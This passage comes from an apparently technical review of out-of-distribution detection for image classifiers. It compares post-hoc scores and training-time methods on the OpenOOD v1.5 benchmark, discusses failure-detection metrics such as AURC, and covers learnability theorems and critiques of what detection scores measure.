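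LogitNorm looks less impressive on ImageNet. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it raised far-OOD AUROC with MSP from 85.2% to 91.5% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 74.6%. An ordinary network scored with SCALE did better on both.

Xu and colleagues propose a compromise, intermediate tensor shaping (ISH), which fine-tunes a trained network for ten epochs. The network computes its outputs and loss as usual, but when ISH updates the final layer, it multiplies each picture's activations by that picture's SCALE factor. In the invented example above, a training picture with a factor of 12.2 would count about 3.5 times as much as one with a factor of 3.5. This is meant to make the network learn most from the pictures that look most typical of the training set.

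With SCALE as the score, ISH raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 81.4% to 84.0% and far-OOD AUROC from 96.5% to 96.8%. But ten more epochs of ordinary training raised near-OOD AUROC to 82.7%, so about half of the near-OOD gain came from longer training. The rest is uncertain because *AdaSCALE* (2025), which tests a later variant of SCALE, reports a near-OOD AUROC of only 76.4% for SCALE on a ResNet-50 trained with ISH. That is lower than the 81.4% Xu and colleagues report for SCALE without ISH, and the reason for the gap is unclear.

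### Large pre-trained models

CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels, strengthen the practical case for leaving a trained network unchanged. Few users could repeat the training of either model, so most can't use methods that need a full training run. They can still use a post-hoc score, train a small classifier on the fixed features, or fine-tune the model.

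These models also affect which scores are available. DINOv2 produces features but has no list of classes, so a distance score works immediately, while MSP and energy require a classifier first. CLIP can classify without further training by comparing a picture's features with those of written class names, and the resulting similarities can serve as logits.

A pre-trained model still needs a good score. In Tao and colleagues' CLIP experiment, replacing MSP with a nearest-neighbour score more than halved FPR95. Training-time methods also remained useful after pre-training, since NPOS did better still.

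Learning without labels doesn't seem to be enough by itself either. Krumpl and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet with the original DINO method, and its average AUROC was 87.5%, slightly below the ordinary baseline's 88.9% in the table above. If DINOv2's features are better for detection, the size and variety of its training data are more likely reasons. Krumpl and colleagues also note that vision transformers, the architecture of DINOv2 and many CLIP models, often detect OOD inputs less well than their accuracy would suggest, perhaps because researchers designed the scores for older networks.

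Very large training sets also make it harder to say which objects are unfamiliar to a network. CLIP's training data probably includes many pictures of any common object that a benchmark treats as OOD. A zebra, for example, can be missing from the user's list of classes even though the network was trained on pictures of zebras. That may make detection easier, because the network has useful features for zebras, but a good result then doesn't show how the network would treat an object that was absent from its training data. Krumpl and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet to avoid this overlap between training data and test objects.

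## Which methods win when all are tested alike

Nearly every training-time method described so far beat MSP in the paper that introduced it. Those wins are hard to compare, and some disappeared when another team repeated the test, as ODIN's did on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10. A fair ranking requires the same networks, the same outliers and the same rules for choosing settings.

### Why the published figures can't be ranked

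Zhang and colleagues reviewed the experiments in more than 100 recent papers from leading conferences and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD sets. This is partly because some researchers pursue the same goal as OOD detection under the name "open-set recognition" and compare their methods mainly with one another. They often split one small dataset, for example by treating six classes of CIFAR-10 as known and the other four as unknown.

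The networks also differ in accuracy. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was about 80% accurate, while the ordinary network in OpenOOD v1.5 is 95% accurate. A method that greatly improves results for a weak classifier may add little to a good one.

Many early papers also tuned their settings on outliers from the test sets, including the settings for ODIN, Lee and colleagues' GAN, and the confidence branch's pixel perturbation.

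The resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet appear in most of the 2018 results, including the confidence branch's pooled test and the leave-out ensemble's best comparisons with ODIN. Zhang and colleagues exclude both sets because the images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. A detector can do well by detecting the artefacts, regardless of what the images show.

The last problem affects only methods that train on outliers. If a network learns to be uncertain about pictures of lemons and the test outliers include lemons, the test measures ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues admit that the first version of OpenOOD had this flaw.

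### The rules of OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 has four training sets. Each comes with outliers for testing and tuning, and all except ImageNet-1K also have outliers for training. ImageNet-1K is the standard thousand-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less compute to experiment with.

| Training set | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests | Outliers for training | Outliers for tuning |
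|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 other ImageNet classes | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 other ImageNet classes | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet classes | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |
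| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. Zhang and colleagues require that the test outliers share no classes with the outliers used for training or tuning. They also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because those images overlapped with CIFAR.

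For the three smaller training sets, OpenOOD v1.5 trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and repeats each experiment three times, which shows how much results vary from run to run. The first version of OpenOOD ran each method only once.

The rules may still slightly favour methods with settings to tune, most of which are post-hoc scores, because the outliers used for tuning come from the same sources as some of the test images. Those for CIFAR come from Tiny ImageNet and those for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, both of which are also test sets, though the tuning and test classes differ.

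### Results on the three smaller training sets

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 post-hoc scores, 10 training-time methods that use no outliers, and 4 that use them. The table covers the main methods. Each cell gives near-OOD AUROC, far-OOD AUROC and classification accuracy, all in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Post-hoc scores** | | | |
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 / 95.06 | 80.27 / 77.76 / 77.25 | 83.34 / 90.13 / 86.37 |
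| Temperature scaling | 88.09 / 90.97 / 95.06 | 80.90 / 78.74 / 77.25 | 83.69 / 90.82 / 86.37 |
| Largest logit | 87.52 / 91.10 / 95.06 | 81.05 / 79.67 / 77.25 | 82.90 / 91.11 / 86.37 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 / 92.96 / 95.06 | 80.18 / 82.40 / 77.25 | 81.57 / 93.16 / 86.37 |
| RMDS | 89.80 / 92.20 / 95.06 | 80.15 / 82.92 / 77.25 | 82.57 / 88.06 / 86.37 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 / 95.06 | 74.98 / 81.70 / 77.25 | 78.68 / 91.26 / 86.37 |
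| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 / 95.06 | 78.20 / 80.58 / 77.25 | 82.38 / 93.90 / 86.37 |
| **Training without outliers** | | | |
| Confidence branch | 89.84 / 92.85 / 94.88 | 71.60 / 68.90 / 76.59 | 79.10 / 90.43 / 85.92 |
| RotPred | 92.68 / 96.62 / 95.35 | 76.43 / 88.40 / 76.03 | 81.59 / 92.56 / 86.37 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 / 96.74 / 94.30 | 78.47 / 81.53 / 76.34 | 82.66 / 93.04 / 86.04 |
| VOS | 87.70 / 90.83 / 94.31 | 80.93 / 81.32 / 77.20 | 82.51 / 91.00 / 86.23 |
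| NPOS | 89.78 / 94.07 / – | 78.35 / 82.29 / – | 79.40 / 94.49 / – |
| **Training with outliers** | | | |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.82 / 96.00 / 94.63 | 88.30 / 81.41 / 76.84 | 84.84 / 89.02 / 85.82 |
| MCD | 91.03 / 91.00 / 94.95 | 77.07 / 74.72 / 75.83 | 83.62 / 88.94 / 86.12 |
| UDG | 89.91 / 94.06 / 92.36 | 78.02 / 79.59 / 71.54 | 74.30 / 82.09 / 68.11 |
| MixOE | 88.73 / 91.93 / 94.55 | 80.95 / 76.40 / 75.13 | 82.62 / 88.27 / 85.71 |

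RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis score that also measures how typical a picture is of the training set as a whole. ViM adds to the logits a measure of how much a picture's features lie outside the main directions of variation in the training features. RotPred trains an extra output to predict how far a picture has been rotated, and scores inputs using both this output and the class prediction.

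Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. As a rough rule, we can ignore any gap smaller than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations. Most standard deviations are below half a point on near-OOD inputs, but some are well above one point on far-OOD inputs.

On CIFAR-10, training-time methods clearly beat post-hoc scores. RotPred beats the best post-hoc score on near-OOD inputs by 2.0 points, and LogitNorm beats the best one on far-OOD inputs by 3.3 points. Both gaps are several times the spread. Outlier Exposure does better than RotPred on near-OOD inputs, with 94.82%.

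On CIFAR-100, the result depends on the kind of outlier. RotPred beats the best post-hoc score by 5.5 points on far-OOD inputs but falls almost four points below plain MSP on near-OOD ones. Perhaps this is because textures look much the same at any angle, which makes their rotation hard to predict, while an unfamiliar animal has an obvious right way up. None of the ten outlier-free training methods beats the largest logit on near-OOD inputs. VOS comes closest, trailing by 0.12 points, which is within the spread. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods excel on small datasets, but on CIFAR-100 this holds only for far-OOD inputs unless the network also trains on outliers.

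On ImageNet-200, the best outlier-free training method for near-OOD inputs, LogitNorm, scores 82.66%, below MSP's 83.34%. On far-OOD inputs, NPOS beats ASH by 0.6 points, slightly more than the spread.

**The confidence branch** improves on MSP by about two points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it is almost nine points worse than MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. On ImageNet-200 it is four points worse on near-OOD inputs and 0.3 points better on far-OOD inputs, a gap barely larger than the spread. DeVries and Taylor tested the branch only on ten-class datasets, and of the three training sets here, it clearly helps only on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. Zhang and colleagues used each method's original settings where they could, so settings chosen for a hundred classes might recover some of the lost points. Even on CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary network does slightly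 better than the branch on near-OOD inputs and equally well on far-OOD inputs.

**VOS** trains the network to separate inputs by energy, so it can be compared with the energy score on an ordinary network. The two differ by more than the spread in only one of six comparisons, far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100, where VOS gains 1.6 points. On near-OOD inputs, VOS and the energy score are almost identical: 87.70% against 87.58% on CIFAR-10, 80.93% against 80.91% on CIFAR-100, and 82.51% against 82.50% on ImageNet-200. Synthesising outliers among the features seems to add very little here.

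Outlier Exposure has the best near-OOD result on all three training sets. It beats the best post-hoc score by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10, 7.3 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on ImageNet-200. On ImageNet-200's far-OOD inputs, however, it scores 1.1 points below plain MSP. There is little reason to collect outliers for the other three outlier-trained methods, and UDG lowers accuracy on ImageNet-200 by 18 points.

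So far I have compared each training method with the best post-hoc score in its column. This favours post-hoc scoring, because the best of the 20 scores changes from column to column, and a user who can't test on outliers like those the model will meet won't know which to pick. A nearest-neighbour score is the best on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 but falls below MSP on ImageNet-200. ASH is the best on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200 but is about 12 points worse than MSP on CIFAR-10.

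Of the 33 alternatives to MSP in these results, only temperature scaling beats MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs for every training set, including ImageNet-1K. Its gains are modest, ranging from 0.06 to 2.33 points, and the smallest are within the spread. A user who cares about only one kind of outlier can do much better with another method.

### At ImageNet's full scale

On ImageNet-1K, the best post-hoc scores outperform the best training-time methods. ASH reaches an AUROC of 78.17% on near-OOD inputs and 95.74% on far-OOD inputs. The best training-time results are 76.52% on near-OOD, from RotPred, and 92.18% on far-OOD, from CIDER, which trains the features of each class to cluster tightly and stay far from those of other classes. The confidence branch reaches 70.66% and 83.94%, below MSP's 76.02% and 85.23%. SCALE, a later post-hoc method, widened the lead over training-time methods.

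But Zhang and colleagues tested only seven training-time methods at this scale. They left out all four outlier-trained methods because they found it hard to collect training outliers that don't overlap with the test outliers. They also left out VOS, NPOS and CSI, another outlier-free method, because these needed more computing power than they had. Where no official network existed, they fine-tuned an ordinary one for 30 epochs instead of training from scratch. They had only one run of each method, so the gaps between methods can't be compared with the variation between runs.

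These results are good evidence that a user with an ordinary ImageNet network should use a post-hoc score rather than retrain the network. They are weaker evidence that training can't help at this scale. In one of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, training with AugMix raises ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best near-OOD result in their ImageNet-1K tests. AugMix is an augmentation recipe that was not designed for OOD detection, though it also did well in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison. It raises MSP's AUROC by only 1.5 points, so most of the gain depends on combining it with a good post-hoc score.

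A different kind of pre-training may matter more than any of this. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's fixed features and compared it with a network of the same architecture trained only on ImageNet labels. The DINOv2 version detected OOD inputs better in every comparison. CLIP, used without further training, was much better than the supervised network on far-OOD inputs, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

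### When the classifier's own mistakes count

In OpenOOD's standard test, a detector should accept every ID picture, including those the classifier gets wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that a test should instead check whether the score catches the classifier's failures, whatever causes them, because most papers on OOD detection say their purpose is to stop a classifier from failing silently.

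The disagreement is sharpest over familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang and colleagues also run a "full-spectrum" test on ImageNet, which adds blurred, stylised and newly collected pictures of the training classes. They count these as ID because a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog. Near-OOD AUROC then falls by more than ten points for most scores, and MSP drops from 76.02% to 60.79%.

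Zhang and colleagues read this drop as a failure of the detectors, but the classifier mislabels about 46% of the ID pictures that the detectors are supposed to accept in this test. Jaeger and colleagues would want the detector to reject those mislabeled pictures, and I think they are right for a user who wants to avoid wrong answers. The full-spectrum test makes more sense for a user who wants to discover new kinds of object without sifting through blurry pictures of familiar ones.

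Jaeger and colleagues therefore measure the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). They sort the classifier's answers from most to least confident, compute the error rate for the first answer, the first two and so on, and average these error rates. For example, if four answers, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.146. It would be 0.063 if the wrong answer came last, and zero if every answer were right.

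A lower AURC is better, and a method can improve it either by ranking mistakes lower in confidence or by making fewer of them. AUROC for detecting mistakes measures only the ranking, so a method that makes the classifier less accurate can still raise AUROC if the new mistakes are easy to detect.

The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for convolutional networks on ID test images. iWildCam has camera-trap photographs of animals, BREEDS groups ImageNet's classes into 13 broad ones, and CAMELYON has slides of tissue that may contain cancer.

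| Test set | MSP | MSP with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | Confidence branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Still, ConfidNet beats plain MSP on three of these six sets. It halves the AURC on CAMELYON, although results there varied a lot between runs. On iWildCam it more than doubles the AURC, which could not have been predicted from the original experiments. The confidence branch again does well on CIFAR-10 and poorly on almost all the other sets.

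MSP with dropout is Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes per picture. It beats plain MSP on all six sets, but the extra passes take more computation. How it compares with ConfidNet depends on the measure. ConfidNet has the higher AUROC for detecting mistakes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as Corbière and colleagues had reported. But AURC also reflects accuracy, and the network trained with dropout is more accurate, so MSP with dropout has the lower AURC on both.

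Jaeger and colleagues also took networks trained with the Deep Gamblers loss, ignored the abstention output, and scored confidence using MSP with dropout instead. This combination had the lowest AURC of all on BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The loss apparently improved the network, even though the abstention output it was meant to train was not the best confidence score.

To test on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues remove the misclassified ID pictures and count every accepted OOD picture as an error. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as outliers, MSP scores 429, ConfidNet 427, Deep Gamblers 422 and the confidence branch 420 (lower is better), so the choice hardly matters. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, MSP scores 533, ConfidNet 552, Deep Gamblers 520 and the confidence branch 617. Zhang and colleagues also found that the confidence branch does badly on CIFAR-100, using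 a different network and measure, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of either set-up.

Scores designed for OOD detection have the opposite weakness, since they do worse on ordinary test pictures. On a vision transformer trained for CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score lowers the AURC from 208 to 185 with Tiny ImageNet as outliers, but raises it from 0.95 to 1.48 on ordinary test pictures. On iWildCam's ordinary test pictures, the AURC rises from 86.1 to 188.

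Jaeger and colleagues also found that many comparisons may handicap MSP by rounding its probabilities. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits. If one class leads the others by more than about 17 logits, its probability rounds to exactly 1, so MSP gives the same score to pictures with leads of 18 and 30. Vision transformers often produce leads this large. On CIFAR-10, storing the numbers with 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 85.85% to 94.90%, a larger gain than most published methods offer. The effect was marginal for most of the convolutional networks.

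### Ignoring the output that training added

Training for confidence may improve a network without making its confidence output the best score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested which score to use on such a network. They trained a VGG-13 network in three ways: with ordinary cross-entropy and a ConfidNet output, with DeVries and Taylor's hints, and with the Deep Gamblers loss. They ran each method five times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They then compared 22 scores on every network, including the confidence output that the training had produced. They also fine-tuned vision transformers.

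The statistical tests use ranks because AURC differs so much between datasets that an average would mostly reflect the hardest ones. Scores are ranked for each combination of datasets, and a Friedman test checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, pairwise tests find the group of scores that includes the winner and whose members can't be told apart, and all scores in that group are treated as joint winners.

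The learned confidence outputs did well at catching mistakes on ID pictures, where MSP also tied for first. On OOD pictures, energy and the largest logit did best on the nearest outliers, and scores based on angles or distances in feature space did best on the furthest. This pattern broadly held for all three kinds of training. Someone who has trained a network with DeVries and Taylor's hints should therefore probably use the confidence output to catch mistakes and the energy score to catch unfamiliar inputs.

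The study ranks scores only within each kind of training, so it doesn't show whether hints produce a better or worse network than ordinary training does. The pairwise tests also aren't corrected for the number of comparisons. A stricter version keeps every reported winner but sometimes adds others, so a score's exclusion from a winning group is less certain than its inclusion.

The choice of outliers is also a step backwards. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use images of scenes, textures and house numbers, and group them as near, mid or far by their CLIP similarity to the training set. OpenOOD treats all three kinds as far-OOD for CIFAR, so even the "near" group is fairly easy by that standard. One of the six outlier sets is the resized version of LSUN that Zhang and colleagues reject for its artefacts.

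Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor that shortlists about eight of the 22 scores for a given network without needing outliers from the user. It uses only the geometry of the network's features, such as how tightly each class clusters. They trained it on VGG-13 networks, applied it to ResNet-18 networks, and measured how far the best score on the shortlist fell behind the best of all 22 in AUGRC, a variant of AURC that counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs. On near outliers, the average gap was 0.93, compared with 2.08 for the best fixed choice of score.

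This comparison favors the predictor because its shortlist has about eight options, while the fixed choice is only one. A random shortlist of the same size has a gap of 1.46, so more than half of the improvement comes from having more options. The user must still choose among the eight. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist.

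### What if the user has the right outliers?

A supporter of outlier training could object that OpenOOD is too strict in forbidding any overlap between training and test outliers. Suppose a park uses a classifier for 20 animal species, and its staff have thousands of photographs of other species that live there. Those species will also appear in front of the cameras, so training on the photographs is sensible, and a benchmark that forbids overlap will understate how much it helps.

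I think this objection is correct, and the effect could be large. Outlier Exposure raised average AUROC by 27 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, where the training outliers probably resembled some of the test classes. It raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points on ImageNet-200, which also has 200 classes but where Zhang and colleagues kept the outlier classes separate. The networks and test sets differ, and the Tiny ImageNet baseline was much weaker, so we can't attribute the whole difference to overlap.

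The rules are not always strict, however. For CIFAR-100, the training outliers and one of the two near-OOD test sets both come from ImageNet. They share no classes, but their images are similar, and Zhang and colleagues attribute Outlier Exposure's seven-point lead to this similarity. They found that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones. The benchmark therefore understates how well the method would work for the park, and probably overstates how well it would work for a user whose training outliers come from a different source than those the model will meet in use.

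If the park had photographs of the right outliers, it could also add the other species to the classifier as ordinary classes, or train a separate network to recognise them, as MARVEL does for medical images. OpenOOD compares Outlier Exposure with methods that don't train on outliers, so its results don't show whether lowering confidence is the best use of the photographs. On ImageNet-200, the network that gained 1.5 points over MSP on near-OOD inputs lost 1.1 on far-OOD ones, so the park might get better at rejecting unlisted animals but slightly worse at rejecting pictures with no animal in them.

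## Whether training can prepare a network for inputs it has never seen

The park's staff know roughly which unlisted animals will walk past their cameras, but most users know much less about what inputs their classifier will receive. Its training data contain a limited number of unfamiliar inputs, or none, but almost anything may arrive once it is in use. Benchmarks can't settle whether training prepares a classifier for such inputs, because their test sets are also limited samples of the unfamiliar. Some researchers have instead tried to prove what any method could learn, or to work out what existing methods measure.

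### When detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a standard definition from learning theory. A learning procedure receives n ID examples and no outliers, then produces a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. Detection is learnable if, as n grows, the procedure's expected error approaches the lowest error any available rule could achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions we consider, so whether detection is learnable depends on which pairs we include.

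Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable if every pair of ID and OOD distributions is allowed. Their proof covers any procedure that has at least two ways of dividing inputs into ID and OOD. The obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap, so the same input could come from either.

Suppose that inputs are single numbers, with ID inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2 and OOD inputs spread evenly from 1 to 3. If 10% of inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts everything up to 2. It wrongly accepts half of the OOD inputs, so its error is 5%. If 90% of inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts only inputs up to 1, which again gives an error of 5%. Using the first rule in the second case would give an error of 45%. The training examples contain no outliers, so they look the same in both cases, and adding more ID examples doesn't help the training procedure select the better rule.

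Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, as with clear photographs of dogs and of trucks. For example, training examples at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 are consistent with ID inputs filling the whole range from 0 to 1, but also with a group of OOD inputs lying between 0.5 and 0.8. Collecting more examples makes the gaps between them smaller, but a group of OOD inputs could still fit inside one.

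Detection becomes learnable if ID and OOD inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart. Suppose τ is 0.3 in the same example, and a rule accepts every input within 0.3 of a training input. The three training inputs then cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The rule can't accept an outlier, because no outlier lies that close to an ID input. It can only err by rejecting ID inputs that are more than 0.3 from every training input, and the user can measure how often this happens on fresh ID data. Garov and Chaudhuri add that if the ID inputs also lie within a region of known width, we can calculate in advance how many training inputs are enough.

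This rule is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ, so the theorem gives conditions under which a post-hoc score needs no outliers. These conditions are demanding, because the user has to know τ and the distance has to reflect the difference between ID and OOD. In pixel distance, an image of a dog on grass may be closer to one of a fox on grass than to one of a dog on a sofa. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the features of a suitably trained network may separate ID from OOD inputs where pixels do not.

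Fang and colleagues also prove that OOD detection can be learned when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, provided that the number of possible inputs is finite and the procedure can choose almost any way of dividing them. Digital pictures meet the first condition, but a CIFAR-sized picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7398 pictures. A procedure could succeed by accepting only the exact pictures in its training set, but that set would have to contain nearly every ID picture.

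These theorems concern guarantees over whole collections of distributions. They rule out a method that works everywhere without assumptions about the outliers, but they don't imply that detection must fail for a particular camera in a particular park.

### What training on outliers estimates

Outlier training makes an assumption about unseen inputs through its choice of outliers. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues derive what this training would estimate if it worked perfectly.

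The simplest case is a network with one output q(x), the probability that x is ID. Let p_in and p_out be the densities of ID inputs and training outliers, and let π be the share of ID inputs in training. At a given x, the expected cross-entropy loss is

−π p_in(x) log q − (1 − π) p_out(x) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q(x) = π p_in(x) / [π p_in(x) + (1 − π) p_out(x)]

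If we write r for the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x), this becomes q = r/(r + λ), where λ = (1 − π)/π. Since q increases with r, the ideal network ranks inputs by the density ratio. Changing π changes the probabilities but not the ranking, so it doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95.

The ratio depends on the outliers as much as on the ID data. Suppose ID inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outliers have the same variance but a mean of either +2 or −2. The table compares two inputs that are equally common among ID data.

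| Input | p_in | Ratio, outliers centred at +2 | Ratio, outliers centred at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.242 | 54.6 | 1 |
| +1 | 0.242 | 1 | 54.6 |

The ideal network rates −1 as far more familiar than +1 when the outliers are on the right, and the reverse when they are on the left. A network trained on the right-hand outliers has an AUROC of 92.1% on them but only 7.9% on the left-hand ones. Training on an equal mixture of both gives 85.5% on each.

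The mixture is a good compromise but worse than knowing which side the outliers will come from. Fang and colleagues prove that if detection is learnable as measured by AUROC, the best possible AUROC on a mixture of two outlier distributions must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs on each. Here the best AUROC on the mixture is 85.5% and the weighted average is 92.1%, so detection is not learnable in this sense.

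Uniform noise has constant density, so when it supplies the outliers, the ratio ranks inputs by p_in alone, which is how common each input is among ID data. That is the ideal ranking, but in practice training against noise teaches a network very little about photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to separate CIFAR-10 from noise. Its AUROC was 100% on noise but averaged 45.9% on seven other OOD sets, slightly worse than guessing.

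Natural photographs make better outliers, but a separate network trained to distinguish ID inputs from outliers still does poorly on near-OOD inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained such a network with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, as the outliers. It scored 99.99% on new OpenImages pictures but only 58.6% on CIFAR-100, where MSP on an ordinary classifier scored 89.6%.

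Outlier Exposure avoids this collapse and reaches 90.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that its ideal output is

p(y|x) = q(x) · p(y|x, in) + (1/K) · [1 − q(x)]

where p(y|x, in) is the ideal classifier's probability for class y. This is the formula that ProoD builds from two separate networks. Confidence is high only if the picture resembles ID data more than the outliers and also clearly belongs to one class. Even if q is misleading for a new kind of outlier, the classifier's own uncertainty may still catch it.

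The choice of outliers still matters a lot. The next table gives FPR95 in percent for CIFAR-10 classifiers, first for an ordinary network and then for one trained with Outlier Exposure.

| Test inputs | Trained on 80 Million Tiny Images | Trained on OpenImages | Trained on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9 → 26.1 | 60.4 → 54.1 | 62.9 → 60.6 |
| LSUN classrooms | 52.7 → 2.0 | 50.0 → 0.0 | 52.7 → 54.3 |
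| Faces | 83.8 → 0.7 | 76.0 → 0.5 | 83.8 → 76.5 |
| Uniform noise | 75.7 → 0.0 | 17.5 → 0.0 | 75.7 → 92.0 |

House numbers work poorly as training outliers for every test set in the table. Lee and colleagues similarly found that training on SVHN did not help with Tiny ImageNet. The two varied collections, 80 Million Tiny Images and OpenImages, both work extremely well on classrooms, faces and noise. On CIFAR-100, however, only 80 Million Tiny Images gives a large improvement, and it is the source of the images in both CIFAR datasets. The OpenImages networks also used stronger data augmentation, so the two columns are not a controlled comparison, though each has its own baseline.

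The formula for Outlier Exposure also has a weakness that better outliers can't remove. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. Only one side of the coin differs by country. If there are 20 countries, the ideal classifier gives each a probability of 5% for a photograph of the common side. Training with poker chips as outliers teaches it to give each country 5% for a chip too. Confidence then can't separate the common side of a genuine coin from a poker chip, although a network trained only to tell coins from chips could do so easily.

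### Two quantities that are not the same as being OOD

A network can be uncertain about the label of a familiar input, such as the coin's common side. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors in general don't measure the probability that a picture comes from a different distribution. Scores such as MSP measure uncertainty about which known class is correct, while scores such as the Mahalanobis distance measure how unusual a picture's features are. Li and colleagues don't think a better formula can fix this.

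A picture can have an uncertain label without being OOD. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, and networks classify them with less confidence. When Li and colleagues used only these pictures as the ID set, the AUROC for separating them from pictures of new classes fell to about 60%. They deliberately chose the hardest ID pictures, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary performance, but it shows that the detector has trouble separating ambiguous pictures of known classes from pictures of new ones.

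A network can confidently label a picture that is out-of-distribution (OOD). Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks, then gave it dogs. It classified many of them as trucks, with almost the same confidence it had in real trucks. Its training only required it to tell trucks from automobiles, so it didn't have to learn what distinguishes trucks from dogs. The problem persists in larger networks. Averaged over three OOD sets and 14 networks trained or fine-tuned for ImageNet, MSP, the largest logit, entropy and energy each had an FPR95 above 60%.

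Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. This network's features lacked the known distance that Garov and Chaudhuri's rule requires.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features and tested it on new ones to measure how much information the features contain. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no such labels. They argue that no score based on those features could avoid the oracle's errors. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC on new ImageNet classes was more than five points below perfect.

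"Irreducible" is too strong for this error, because a linear oracle has limited training data and can miss a difference that a curved boundary would capture. The experiment is still useful for separating two kinds of failure. If the oracle fails, the features probably lack the information. If the oracle succeeds and the detector fails, the features contain the information but the score doesn't use it.

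Li and colleagues found a lot of the second kind. They used both ID and OOD images to choose the main directions of variation in the features, then computed the Mahalanobis score from those directions alone. This raised AUROC on new ImageNet classes by more than ten points on average. But the same directions made detection of textures and of plants and animals worse, so a user without the right outliers can't tell which directions to keep.

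### How far the criticism reaches

The confidence branch seems especially likely to fail on unseen inputs, because it learns only which training images are difficult and uses the same last layer of features as the classifier. If dogs are absent from training and a dog has the same features in that layer as a truck, the branch has to give them the same confidence. Training the branch jointly with the classifier could change those features, but the loss doesn't reward the network for learning what distinguishes a dog from a truck.

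The case against ordinary ensembles is less complete. Li and colleagues argue that models disagree because ID data is limited, and that with unlimited data they would agree even though OOD inputs would still exist. To demonstrate this, they kept the features of a ResNet-18 fixed and fitted only a last layer with a range of plausible weights. As training data increased, the range narrowed and OOD detection got worse.

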